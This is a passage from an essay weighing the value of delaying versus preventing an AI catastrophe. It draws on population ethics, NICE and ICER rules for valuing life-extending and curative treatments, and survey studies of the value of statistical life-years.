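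This argument is more convincing when applied to the misfortune of being the last generation than to an AI catastrophe. Exactly one generation must come last, so postponing that misfortune only passes it to a later generation. But a last generation could live full lives and have no children. An AI catastrophe would also kill people about 45 years early on average, and no law of physics requires that to happen to anyone.

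Handfield replies instead that deferring extinction always benefits the people who would otherwise have been last. The new last generation can't complain that the delay made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. So at every date there is a person-affecting reason to wait and none to hurry. For AI, this argument supports even a pause that is certain to end in catastrophe, as long as hurrying would bring no medical benefits to people now alive.

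Handfield recognises that the same reasoning leaves out how badly life might go for the people born because of the delay. He expects that impartial reasons will one day favour ending the species, while the people then alive will have strong personal reasons to go on. Stoner (2024) likewise argues in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* that preferring earlier extinction is coherent and need not be misanthropic.

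A person can also think extinction is neither good nor bad in itself and still want to delay an AI catastrophe. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes a position on which what matters is doing the best for each person who does or ever will exist. A catastrophe would fail billions of such people whether or not it ended the species.

Others reject Lenman's starting point because they think a longer human future is better even if no particular person gains from it. One possible reason is the welfare of the people who would live in it. Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently added values relating to the existence of humanity itself. Frick considers the idea, in *On the survival of humanity* (2020), that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that people should respond by sustaining it. On either view, delaying an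 inevitable catastrophe by ten years achieves little, because it adds about 1.3 billion lives, none of them longer than ten years, and a decade to the history of the species.

In a paper summarised by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton raises a further problem for adding up happiness. A large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Anyone who values a pause for the future it protects therefore has to ask what that future would be like.

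Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, sets out an argument that would make almost any rescue look worthless. If humanity had not died out on a given date, the same cause would most likely have killed everyone slightly later, so extinction on that date would be only a small loss. He compares this to a young woman who is killed when she steps in front of a bus. Had she not died that day, she would probably have been badly injured and died within weeks, but it would be absurd to conclude that the accident deprived her of only a few weeks of life.

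It is natural to compare her death with a day on which the bus missed her. The equivalent for AI is to compare the catastrophe with a world free of the danger. This comparison correctly measures how bad the catastrophe is, but not what a policy achieved. If regulators stop one dangerous launch and a rival company carries out another a year later, the regulators have delayed the catastrophe by a year, however much was at stake.

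### The old, the young and the worse off

Even among people alive today, the best launch date depends on age. Suppose a launch now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and success gives everyone 1,400 years. On the 2026 life table, a 25-year-old can expect the longest life if the launch comes in about 20 years, and a 50-year-old if it comes in about nine. Anyone over about 70 does best with an immediate launch, because they are likely to die before safety work has removed much of the risk.

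Adding up everyone's life-years treats these conflicting interests equally. Many writers on public policy prefer to give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people can't wait for better odds, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose and more to gain.

He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, despite being younger, but this is doubtful. UN estimates put the median age at about 19 in Africa and 43 in Europe, while life expectancy at birth is about 64 and 80. Subtracting median age from life expectancy gives about 45 remaining years in Africa and 37 in Europe. Both figures are too low, the African one by more, because more Africans die in early childhood. The conditions poor people live in now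 may still be a reason to hurry.

Age itself can also make someone count as badly off, and Bostrom considers four ways of judging this:

| Who is worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | The young | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | Depends on medical progress | Unclear |
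| People who may not reach about 70 | The young | Later |

Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. Only one dose of a treatment is available, and it would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim, since either of them would live to 30 without it.

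Judging people by their whole lifespan fits that case better. Bostrom thinks this would usually favour the old in rich countries, because today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress and should live to a greater age than people who are now about 80. He is unsure about poor countries. For the world as a whole, it would probably favour the young. According to the life table, a newborn can expect to die at 73.8 and an 80-year-old at 88.5, and the UN expects life expectancy to rise by only about four years in the next three decades. The exception is if a breakthrough against ageing is coming without superintelligence, because the unluckiest people would then be those who die just before it.

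The last row of the table is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer than that makes a person little better off. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise miss a normal lifespan. Unlike the full cup view, the fair innings argument is about getting one's share. If everyone else started living to 500, a person who died at 80 would have had less than their share of life, but would still have had a full cup. The fair innings argument therefore favours the young today, but it could give old people a serious grievance if they died shortly before a successful launch.

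The full cup view greatly changes how much risk is acceptable. In a strict version, years after 70 count for nothing. A five-year-old can already expect about 61 of the 65 years between now and 70, so even a perfect cure for ageing would add only about 4 more that count. The highest risk worth accepting for that child falls from 95% to about 5%, the bottom of the range Greenblatt guessed for common-sense concern about living people. If life after success would be twice as good, the limit rises to about 50%. People over 70 have nothing at stake in the strict version, so the decision depends only on people under 70.

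Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it. If superintelligence restored people to youthful health and their friends were still around, he sees no reason why their 71st year should be worth less than their 30th. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives underestimated how much they wanted to live.

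The study is good evidence that old people value more time, even in poor health. It doesn't address whether an 80-year-old's claim to more time is as strong as a child's when the two conflict. A person could accept everything Bostrom says about the value of later years and still refuse to risk a child's first 70 years to give someone else those later years.

### What people want besides more years

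These comparisons all assume that people care only about their own lives. Häggström and other critics of Bostrom's paper objected that people also care about their children and the survival of humanity. Some people also want to go on living in a world they understand.

The wish for humanity to continue may be very strong. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that, in a specific sense, people's own survival matters less to them than humanity's. One of his examples comes from *The Children of Men*, a novel in which no child has been born for 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but the approaching end of the species makes it hard for people to see the point of much of what they do.

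If Scheffler is right, counting life-years overstates the value of a pure postponement. People who knew the catastrophe was coming in ten years would get less out of those years. Even someone who died peacefully during the pause would have lost something, because the causes and institutions they cared about would end soon afterwards.

As a rough calculation, suppose each person values humanity's long-term survival as much as 20 extra years of their own life. Preventing an otherwise immediate and certain catastrophe is then worth about 65 years to the average person instead of 45. Postponing it by ten years is still worth 9.6 years, so the value of the delay falls from 21% to 15% of the value of prevention.

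How much people care about humanity's future is disputed. Sceptics point to falling birth rates and the world's slow response to climate change, and Bostrom notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on later generations. Habryka replied that rules for storing nuclear waste cover hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. His second point is stronger, because a couple who decide against a third child haven't shown that they would accept a risk of human extinction. But it also hasn't been shown that most people would give up 20 years, or even two, for the sake of humanity's survival.

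Bostrom answers the general objection by saying that he was studying one part of a larger question. He thinks the interests of existing people could be one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", in which delegates for competing moral theories bargain. Much of his earlier work took the impersonal view, and he considers it normal in philosophy to work out what each position implies before combining the positions.

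This is a reasonable way to do research, but the results are hard to combine. Lewis used the same image of a parliament to argue for spending more on reducing extinction risk. It works well there because the party of existing people and the party of future generations both want the risk to fall and disagree only about how much to spend. On when to launch superintelligence, they can want dates decades apart. The outcome then depends on how many seats each party holds, which Bostrom's calculations don't determine.

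## How health systems value prolonging life and curing disease

A health service can't afford every treatment that would postpone a death, so it has to put a value on postponing one. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this, and it recommends about 70 treatments a year to the National Health Service (NHS). NICE scores a drug that adds three months of life on the same scale as a drug that cures a disease. Delaying an AI catastrophe differs from preventing one in much the same way, so the rules for medicines are a tested way to compare them.

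### Three extra months and a cure on one scale

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures health benefits by multiplying each year of life by its quality, where 1 is full health. Suppose a 60-year-old with cancer has one year to live at a quality of 0.5. One drug adds six months at the same quality. Another cures the patient, who then lives for 20 years at a quality of 0.8. The table shows how many QALYs each drug adds, with and without discounting.

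| QALYs gained | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six more months | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Cure | 15.5 | 13.3 | 11.1 |

NICE usually discounts at 3.5% and accepts a maximum cost of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. On that basis, the NHS could pay roughly £6,000 to £8,400 for the six months and £277,000 to £388,000 for the cure.

The score for the cure is mostly a forecast, because trials often last only two or three years. To make the forecast, analysts can use a mixture-cure model. It assumes that the treatment cures a share *π* of patients, who then face only background mortality, while the others go on dying of the disease. The share of all patients still alive after *t* years is

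*S*(*t*) = *B*(*t*) × [*π* + (1 − *π*) × *U*(*t*)]

Here *B*(*t*) is the share who would be alive if they faced only background mortality, and *U*(*t*) is the share of uncured patients whom the disease hasn't yet killed. As the uncured die, the curve flattens near *π*. Analysts look for this plateau in the trial data and choose the *π* that fits best.

Data from a short trial can fit a cure and a long remission almost equally well. In the example below, one treatment cures 30% of patients, and the rest live for a year on average. The other cures nobody, but 42% of patients have a slow form of the disease with a death rate of 10% a year, and the rest live for about nine months on average. The figures exclude deaths from other causes.

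| | 30% cured | Nobody cured |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after 1 year | 56% | 54% |
| Alive after 2 years | 39% | 39% |
| Alive after 10 years | 30% | 15% |
| Average years lived in the first 20 | 6.7 | 4.1 |

After two years the trials look the same, but over 20 years the real cure gives patients over 60% more life.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) assesses whether medicines are worth their prices in the United States. In November 2019, after a year of work with NICE and Canada's agency, it adopted special rules for this problem (ICER, 2019). The rules cover treatments that take less than a year and promise large lifelong benefits. Under ICER's *Adapted Value Assessment Methods for High-Impact “Single and Short-Term Therapies” (SSTs)* (2022), analysts use cure models where they are relevant, and try several kinds of model when the data cover too short a period to show a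 lasting plateau. They also publish an optimistic and a conservative scenario, because the length of the benefit usually matters more than any other assumption. If they know the price, they calculate how many years the benefit would have to last for the treatment to meet a standard such as $150,000 per QALY.

NICE asks for scenarios in which the effect of a treatment stops, fades or lasts. The same practice would suit estimates of how much AI policy reduces risk, many of which assume that the reduction is permanent.

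### Extra weight for the sickest patients

NICE normally treats all QALYs as equal, but in 2009 it made an exception for people close to death. Committees could give extra weight to a treatment, in practice about 1.7 times, if it met three conditions:

1. Patients normally had less than 24 months to live.
2. The treatment normally added at least three months.
3. The group of patients was small, normally under 7,000.

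Critics thought this rule too narrow and objected that it ignored improvements in quality of life, as the research organisation OHE (the Office of Health Economics) recounts. In 2022 NICE replaced it with a weight for severity, which depends on how much future health patients lose under current care. If *Q*ₕ is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex can normally expect, and *Q*꜀ is the number that patients can expect, then

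absolute shortfall = *Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀

proportional shortfall = (*Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀) / *Q*ₕ

Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, gives the example of 20-year-olds who would normally live another 60 years in full health. A disease leaves them with 50 years at half of full health, or 25 QALYs. Their absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and their proportional shortfall is 58%. A real appraisal would discount both totals at 3.5% before comparing them with NICE's limits:

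| Weight on each QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 85% | Under 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 or more |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. The 60-year-old with cancer has a proportional shortfall of 96%, so each QALY counts as 1.7. The weight is the same for both drugs because it depends on the patient's condition, not on what the treatment does. The NHS would therefore pay more for either drug, but the cure would still be worth about 46 times as much as the six months.

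For a few very rare diseases, NICE uses a different weight that does favour cures. The weight is 1 for treatments that add 10 QALYs or fewer per patient, and rises steadily to 3 at 30 QALYs. The usual limit for these treatments is £100,000 per QALY, so it can reach £300,000 per QALY for those with the largest benefits.

On 1 December 2025, NICE announced that its ordinary limit would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The increase was announced alongside a trade deal with the United States and was the first formal one since NICE was created in 1999 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*). The new range took effect in April 2026, and NICE expects it to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. The severity weights didn't change.

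### A lower discount rate for cures

Discounting reduces the measured value of cures most, because so much of their benefit comes late. At 3.5% a year, a year of life 40 years from now counts a quarter as much as a year of life today. NICE allows committees to consider 1.5% instead if a treatment is for people who would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and is likely to keep them healthy for a very long time. The exception dates back to 2011, when the appraisal of mifamurtide, a bone cancer drug, led to NICE's *Discounting of health benefits in special circumstances*.

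NICE committees have rarely used a different discount rate. By May 2019 they had accepted one fully in one appraisal and partly in another, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. They often refused because of doubts about long-term effects. NICE now says that its approach to treatments that can cure lets the NHS pay about 10% more on average.

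A 2021 review by NICE found evidence for lowering its standard discount rate to 1.5%, but its 2026 manual still uses 3.5%. ICER discounts costs and benefits at 3%, including for cures, because it sees no convincing reason to treat cures differently and wants its assessments to be comparable.

Members of the public who considered the question for NICE were more sympathetic to exceptions. *How should NICE assess future costs and health benefits?* reports that most of the panel agreed NICE should sometimes depart from its 3.5% discount rate, and that some mentioned treatments that bring a very large benefit or a total cure.

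### What the public thinks a dying patient's time is worth

NICE introduced the 2009 rule without much evidence that the public wanted it. The health economist Koonal Shah and colleagues then began looking for such evidence. For *Valuing health at the end of life* (2011), Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo interviewed 21 staff and students at the University of Sheffield. They asked each person whether to give six more months to a patient with one year to live or to a patient of the same age with ten years to live. Sixteen chose the patient with one year, usually because that patient had less time to prepare for death. When the patient with one year left was nine years older, so that both patients would die at the same age without the extra months, only 12 chose that patient.

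A much larger experiment gave less support to the rule. In *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2015), 3,969 adults in England and Wales each chose ten times which of two patients to treat. Without treatment, the patients would live for three months to five years, in full health or at 50% health. Treatment added up to a year of life, improved quality of life, or did both.

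People's choices depended far more on the size of the benefit than on how close the patient was to death. Shah and colleagues ranked all 110 possible patients by how likely people were to choose them. Patients in the top and bottom halves had almost the same average time to live without treatment (2.27 and 2.23 years), but those in the top half gained an average of 1.20 QALYs from treatment, compared with 0.31 in the bottom half. When treatment offered both patients the same improvement and one was worse off in both length and quality of life, people chose the better-off patient 66% of the time.

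People were still somewhat more likely to choose a patient who met NICE's conditions on life expectancy and extra months of life. In the statistical model, meeting them was worth about as much as two more months in full health. But part of this preference was for larger benefits, because the conditions require treatment to add at least three months. When Shah and colleagues tested short life expectancy alone, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

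The experiment is good evidence about patients who all have less than five years to live, but not about whether people would choose ten more years for one patient over 45 for another. Nearly 10% of respondents also failed to choose the patient who would clearly gain more, although leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. *Valuing Health at the End of Life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2012) describes two extra questions in which people were less willing to treat a patient who had known about the illness for two years than one who had just found out.

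A later review by Shah and others, which OHE cites, found that British studies typically didn't support extra weight at the end of life. There is more support for weighting by severity. In *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, a survey of 990 people, the value of health gains rose with patients' shortfall, then levelled off beyond a proportional shortfall of 65%. NICE gives no extra weight below 85% unless the absolute shortfall is large. The drug industry's trade association, whose members would benefit from larger weights, paid for the survey, according to Pharmacy Business' *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions*. NICE and the health department have commissioned a bigger study that could inform the weights, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

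### A ten-year delay scored as a medicine

On this scale, delaying a catastrophe is like giving everyone a drug that prolongs life, and preventing it is like a cure. Without discounting, a ten-year delay was worth 22% of prevention at a constant hazard of 2.5%. A discount rate *δ* simply adds to the hazard:

share of prevention's value = 1 − e^(−(*m* + *δ*)*D*)

Health economists would use a life table instead of a constant hazard, as Wailoo recommends for NICE's appraisals. The last column uses the 2026 world life table, for a catastrophe that would otherwise happen immediately.

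| Discount rate | Who uses it | Share, constant hazard of 2.5% | Share, 2026 life table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | 21% |
| 1.5% | NICE, for some cures | 33% | 29% |
| 3% | ICER | 42% | 37% |
| 3.5% | NICE, normally | 45% | 40% |

Discounting reduces the value of both delay and prevention, but it reduces the value of prevention more. At a 3.5% discount rate, using the life table, the value of the delay falls from 80 billion life-years to 68 billion, while that of prevention falls from 372 billion to 171 billion. A delay of 13 or 14 years is then worth half as much as prevention, compared with about 25 years when all years count equally. The value of delay relative to prevention rises most for the young. For a five-year-old, a ten-year delay goes from 14% of the value of prevention to about a third.

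NICE's exception for cures would undo much of this. Prevention could qualify for the 1.5% discount rate because it would let people who would otherwise die live out their lives, but a ten-year delay wouldn't qualify because its benefit doesn't last for a very long time. With prevention discounted at 1.5% and the delay at 3.5%, the delay is worth 27% as much as prevention.

NICE's extra weight for treatments of very rare diseases would favour prevention even more. A delay adds just under ten years per person, too few to earn extra weight. Prevention adds 45 years, or about 21 after discounting at 3.5%. Its weight would be 3 based on the undiscounted total or about 2 based on the discounted one, which would reduce the value of a delay from 40% of prevention's to 13% or 19% respectively. NICE has reserved this weight for tiny groups of patients, so it could hardly apply to the world's population,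 but it shows that a health system can deliberately value one large benefit above several small ones with the same total.

Which percentage to use depends on the purpose. A government that discounts other benefits at 3.5% should use the same rate when it compares a pause with building hospitals. But the 21% or 22% is better for measuring how much life people would get, because once a person reaches their 50th year, it isn't worth less to them just because it used to be far away.

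### The chance of a later cure

A patient who lives longer may still be alive when a better treatment arrives. Shah and colleagues told participants in their large experiment to ignore this possibility, because a few extra months seldom give researchers time to find a cure. Ten years might be enough time to cure a disease or make AI safe.

ICER lets its committees vote on whether a treatment improves patients' access to future treatments, but it doesn't add this benefit to the QALY total. It worries about counting the same benefit twice, and about considering only extra factors that make treatments look better. It therefore also asks whether a treatment could make later ones less effective, a concern that had come up with some treatments for haemophilia and childhood blindness. A pause in AI could likewise make a lasting solution easier or harder to reach.

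Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a permanent solution by the end of a ten-year pause. People still alive at the end of the pause would have 292 billion life-years left, so that chance adds an expected 58 billion to the 80 billion from the pause itself. The total is 37% of the value of prevention, without discounting or any benefit from AI medicine. A 50% chance would raise this to 61%. The prospect of a solution can therefore affect the value of a pause more than the choice between NICE's two discount rates.

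### When everyone is the patient

If a catastrophe were certain and immediate, everyone would meet NICE's test for severe illness. An 80-year-old and a child would both lose all their remaining health, so both would have a proportional shortfall of 100%, and every QALY would get a weight of 1.7. The 2009 rule would probably have given no extra weight, because it was limited to small groups of patients and the catastrophe would affect 8.3 billion people.

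No extra weight applies at the levels of risk that most people have in mind. NICE works with average expected QALYs, so a 20% risk of immediate death produces a proportional shortfall of 20%, which is too low to qualify. If each year counts as one in full health, the average person has about 21 discounted QALYs left. The risk would therefore have to reach 58% for the absolute shortfall to qualify for a weight of 1.2, and 87% for a weight of 1.7. Only someone about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk high enough to apply the full weight.

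Severity weights also can't determine whether delaying or preventing a catastrophe is better. Both options help the same people, who face the same danger, so both get the same weight, as the two cancer drugs did. The weight could only affect how AI safety compares with other uses of money.

NICE's extra weight for severe conditions could also affect the argument that a pause sacrifices people whom AI medicine might have saved. NICE measures a patient's health shortfall against other people of the same age and sex, so an 85-year-old who is as healthy as most 85-year-olds has no shortfall, even though death is near. By this definition ageing isn't a severe condition. Most people who die of old age during a pause would therefore get no extra weight, while the victims of a catastrophe that was certain to happen would.

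But the definition uses today's lifespans as the norm. If superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life, the obvious comparison would be with someone who had received the treatment, and everyone alive today would have an enormous shortfall. NICE's rule can't be used to decide which comparison is right, because its committees have never had to assess a medicine that changed the normal lifespan.

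### Where the comparison with medicine fails

In a trial of several hundred patients, some relapse and others don't, so analysts can estimate how many the treatment has cured. For extinction, humanity has only one survival curve, which stays flat until it drops to zero, and there is no second world to compare it with. Ten years without a catastrophe after an AI launch could therefore mean either that the danger was over or that the catastrophe was still to come.

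The QALY total is also the same whether a million deaths happen on one day or over a century. This matters little when a committee compares cancer drugs, but it means that QALYs, like Jones's model, leave out the idea that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

A cure also doesn't normally risk killing everyone, though some treatments do kill patients. ICER describes a choice between a standard treatment with a 2% chance of surviving five years and a new one that offers a 10% to 15% chance but is more likely to kill the patient early. ICER thinks having this choice is valuable because patients differ in how much risk they want to take, but whoever launches superintelligence would make the choice for everyone at once.

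NICE's approach to uncertainty could still be useful for decisions about AI. Its committees ask for stronger evidence when a decision would have a larger effect on the NHS, and they consider the consequences of being wrong. Before using the 1.5% rate, they must be satisfied that the appraisal has addressed any costs the NHS couldn't recover, perhaps through a deal with the company. They can also allow temporary use of a promising medicine while researchers collect more data. The nearest equivalent for AI is the period of closely controlled systems that Greenblatt proposes. No company could compensate for an AI launch that killed everyone, so the same principles would require far better evidence for a launch than for any drug.

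The last difference is that the NHS has a fixed budget. NICE's limit of £25,000 to £35,000 is meant to reflect the care that other patients lose when the NHS buys something new. Members of the public in a discussion for NICE changed their views significantly when they learned about this trade-off, and were surprised that NICE doesn't know which care is lost.

A limit of this kind works only for spending that is small compared with the whole budget. At £25,000 per QALY, delaying a certain and immediate catastrophe by ten years would be worth about £1,700 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year. ICER has faced a smaller version of this problem. Its usual method can justify a price of more than $80 million for curing one severe form of haemophilia, because the cure would save the cost of very expensive lifelong treatment. In some cases, ICER therefore also calculates a price that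 counts only half of such savings, or at most $150,000 of them a year.

The main harms of a pause in AI would be lost income and slower medical progress, which would affect people in every country, including many who had no say in the decision. The pause would not draw on a health budget. Some ordinary health care would also lose most of its value if a catastrophe were close. A hip replacement that normally helps for 15 years would help for only one if everyone were going to die next year. The price of a QALY in today's hospitals is therefore a poor guide to what people should give up to avoid extinction.

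## Whether people prefer a short-lived or a lasting cut in their risk of death

Adding up life-years or QALYs treats two gains of the same size as equally good, however people receive them. By that method, postponing an immediate 20% risk of catastrophe by ten years is worth as much as lowering that risk to just under 16%. The table shows how the two outcomes differ for someone who will live exactly 45 more years unless AI kills them.

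| Outcome | Risk postponed by ten years | Risk lowered to 15.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Dies at once | 0% | 15.6% |
| Dies after ten years | 20% | 0% |
| Lives 45 years | 80% | 84.4% |
| Average years lived | 38 | 38 |

Someone who mainly fears dying soon would choose the postponement, while someone who mainly wants a full lifespan would choose the lower risk. Economists have asked members of the public to make similar choices about ordinary causes of death.

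### The price of a life and the price of a year

The value per statistical life (VSL) puts a price on small cuts in the risk of death. The value per statistical life-year, or VSLY, is what people will pay for a small gain in life expectancy, scaled up to one year. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, link the two. A cut in this year's risk raises life expectancy by roughly the size of the cut multiplied by the years a survivor has left, so

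VSL ≈ VSLY × remaining life expectancy

Someone with 40 years left who avoids a one-in-10,000 risk of death gains 0.004 years of life expectancy, or about a day and a half. If they would pay $1,000 for that, their value of a statistical life is $10 million and their value of a statistical life-year is $250,000. If they discount later years at 3%, the 40 years count as about 23, and each discounted year is worth more than $400,000.

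The formula gives a single price for a year of life only if people don't care which change in risk gives them that year. Infinitely many different changes in the risk of death could add the same day and a half. In *Valuing gains in life expectancy*, Jones-Lee, Chilton and colleagues think a typical person is unlikely to find them all equally good, so they doubt that there is a single VSLY even for people of the same age.

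### Three programmes with the same gain

Three surveys used the same design to test whether people prefer a short-lived or a lasting cut in their risk of death. *How would you like your gain in life expectancy to be provided?* (Nielsen, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 129 people aged about 40 in Newcastle, England. *Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains* (Hammitt and Tunçel, 2015) surveyed 1,024 French adults online, and Hammitt and Tunçel's 2023 study surveyed 1,052 Americans.

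In the two online surveys, each person first saw the average risk of death in each coming decade for someone of their age and sex. They then compared three free programmes. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard at time *t*, the programmes change it to:

- *h*(*t*) − *c* for ten years, and *h*(*t*) afterwards (temporary)
- *h*(*t*) − *a* for life (constant)
- *h*(*t*) × (1 − *p*) for life (proportional)

The researchers chose *c*, *a* and *p* so that all three programmes added the same amount to life expectancy. The temporary cut therefore had to be much larger while it lasted. For a French man in his twenties, it removed about 23% of his risk of dying in his thirties, while the proportional programme removed 0.73% of his risk in every decade. Both added about five weeks to his life expectancy.

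The temporary programme prevents early deaths, so it makes the age at death more predictable. The proportional programme reduces the risk of death most in old age, when that risk is highest, and makes the age at death less predictable. People who are risk-averse about the length of their lives should therefore rank the temporary programme first, the constant one second and the proportional one last. Risk-seeking people should have the reverse ranking, and risk-neutral people should be indifferent.

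| Survey | Gain in life expectancy | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Contradictory choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 129 people | 6 months | 22% | 6% | 23% | 9% |
| France, 1,024 people | 30 to 37 days | 14% | 23% | 16% | 15% |
| United States, 1,052 people | About 7 to 28 days | 12% | 13% | 20% | 12% |

In every sample, less than a quarter of people held any one of the three attitudes. Most of the remaining people ranked the programmes consistently, but in an order that fits none of the three attitudes. In France, the most common of these orders, chosen by 13%, put the constant programme first, then the proportional one, then the temporary one.

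In direct comparisons, somewhat more people preferred lasting protection to temporary protection. In France, 44% preferred the constant programme to the temporary one, 27% preferred the temporary one and 29% were indifferent. People also preferred the proportional programme to the temporary one, by roughly 40% to 30%.

The answers weren't random, since people choosing at random would have contradicted themselves about half the time. Hammitt and Tunçel also offered the French respondents a version of one programme that did nothing for 10 or 20 years and then gave more protection to make up for the delay. Of those classed as risk-seeking, 81% took the delayed version, while 77% of the risk-averse refused it.

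But some people answered carelessly. Of the 448 who preferred the constant programme to the temporary one, 67 still chose it after its benefit had fallen to zero, including 57 who had been told this in a message. People who were indifferent between all three programmes finished the survey in a median of 8 minutes, compared with 14 for all respondents. Nielsen and colleagues interviewed people in person, after a practice gamble for real rewards, and found far fewer indifferent people. The online surveys therefore probably overstate how many people are risk-neutral.

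Many people felt strongly about whether their gain came from a short-lived or a lasting cut in risk. On average, the English respondents would give up about two of their six months to have the rest in the form they preferred. In France, the median person would give up more than half.

These results give no general reason to give temporary protection more or less weight. A government that gave a bonus to either lasting cuts in AI risk or immediate protection would go against the wishes of a large minority. Counting every life-year equally is a reasonable compromise for a whole population, but it describes most individuals' preferences poorly. The respondents were also thinking only of their own deaths. In the American survey, parents of children under 18 were over-represented among the risk-averse, and an AI catastrophe would threaten their children as well.

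### About $500,000 for a year of life

The American survey also asked each person how much they would pay over ten years for each of three programmes, which added about 7, 18 and 28 days of life. Hammitt and Tunçel estimated an average VSLY of $523,000 among people whose rankings were consistent, and found no significant difference overall between the temporary, constant and proportional programmes.

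A value of $523,000 per QALY is about five times the $100,000 per QALY at which Shulman and Thornley's package fails the cost-benefit test if only people already alive count. At the higher value, the benefit to those people would be about $1.7 trillion, more than four times the package's cost.

The $523,000 average has two problems. First, people paid too little attention to the size of the gain. They would pay only about twice as much for the 28-day programme as for the 7-day one, so the value per year of life fell from $833,000 to $400,000. Second, a few very large valuations dominate the average. In the main statistical model, the mean payment is about 200 times the median, which implies a mean of roughly $2,100 a year for the 18-day programme and a median of about $10. A simpler model that does not rely on this ratio gives an average about 25% lower. The $523,000 is in line with American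 estimates based on wages for dangerous jobs, but it is a poor guide to what a typical person would pay.

### One year of protection or a lifetime of it

In the three-programme surveys, the temporary cut was larger so that the gains would be equal. In practice, a temporary cut is often the same size as a lasting one but ends sooner, so it adds less life.

Johannesson, Johansson and Lofgren (1997), in *On the Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, asked a random sample of Swedes to value a "blip", an immediate cut of two in 10,000 in the risk of dying over the next year. The answers implied a VSL of $3 million to $7 million. Johannesson and colleagues use the value of a blip as a lower bound for the value of a permanent cut, since a permanent cut includes the first year's protection. But a permanent cut may be worth far more than this bound. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, a cut of two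 in 10,000 adds about three days to life expectancy if it lasts one year and about two months if it lasts for life.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) was highest at age 40 and lower for both younger and older people. If each year of life had a fixed price, the VSL would instead fall steadily with age, because older people have fewer years left to lose. Willingness to pay therefore doesn't support the calculations that give children the largest stake in preventing a catastrophe. Those calculations rest on a moral decision to count years equally.

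How researchers describe a benefit can determine whether people notice how long it lasts. In a 2001 study that Hammitt and Tunçel describe, Morris and Hammitt asked separate groups to value a pneumonia vaccine given at 60 or at 70. Some people read that it would lower their risk of death by 0.2 percentage points every year after vaccination. They would pay about the same for either vaccine, although the earlier one gave ten more years of protection. Others read that it would add 11 months to their life expectancy at 60 or five months at 70, and they would pay 1.6 times as much for the earlier one.

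People who hear only that a policy halves the yearly risk from AI may likewise overlook whether it does so for five years or for good. Stating the gain in life expectancy corrects this, but it may lead people to picture extra years in old age, which they seem to value little. In two studies from the 1990s, Johannesson and Johansson asked adults about raising life expectancy at age 75 from ten years to 11. Their answers implied a VSLY of $1,500 or less, hundreds of times below the American figure. An extra year at the end of a long life seems remote, and people may expect to spend it in poor health. Delaying an imminent catastrophe would give people the years just ahead of them, so applying these valuations to a pause would make it look much less valuable than it is.

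### Patients who gamble on a long survival

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, and patients with serious illnesses do often gamble. Hammitt and Tunçel cite three surveys in which cancer patients chose between a fixed survival time and a gamble with the same average:

| Survey | Patients | Average survival | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakdawalla and colleagues (2012) | 150 | 18 or 24 months | 77% |
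| Shafrin and colleagues (2017) | 165 | 4 years | About 65% |
| Reed and colleagues (2021) | 200 | 2 years | 51% |

The gambles offered a small chance of living much longer than average. In the last survey, the gamble was a 10% chance of ten years and a 90% chance of 1.1 years. That survey also let patients say they were indifferent, and 14% did. If those patients had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about 58% of all patients would have taken the gamble, which is still below the 77% but closer to it than the reported result.

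These are the preferences of people who expect to die soon, and healthy people seem much less willing to gamble. According to *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 24% of patients would accept a treatment with side effects for a 1% chance of living longer, compared with 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians. In an earlier study by Slevin and colleagues, 53% of cancer patients would accept an aggressive treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, compared with 19% of the control group.

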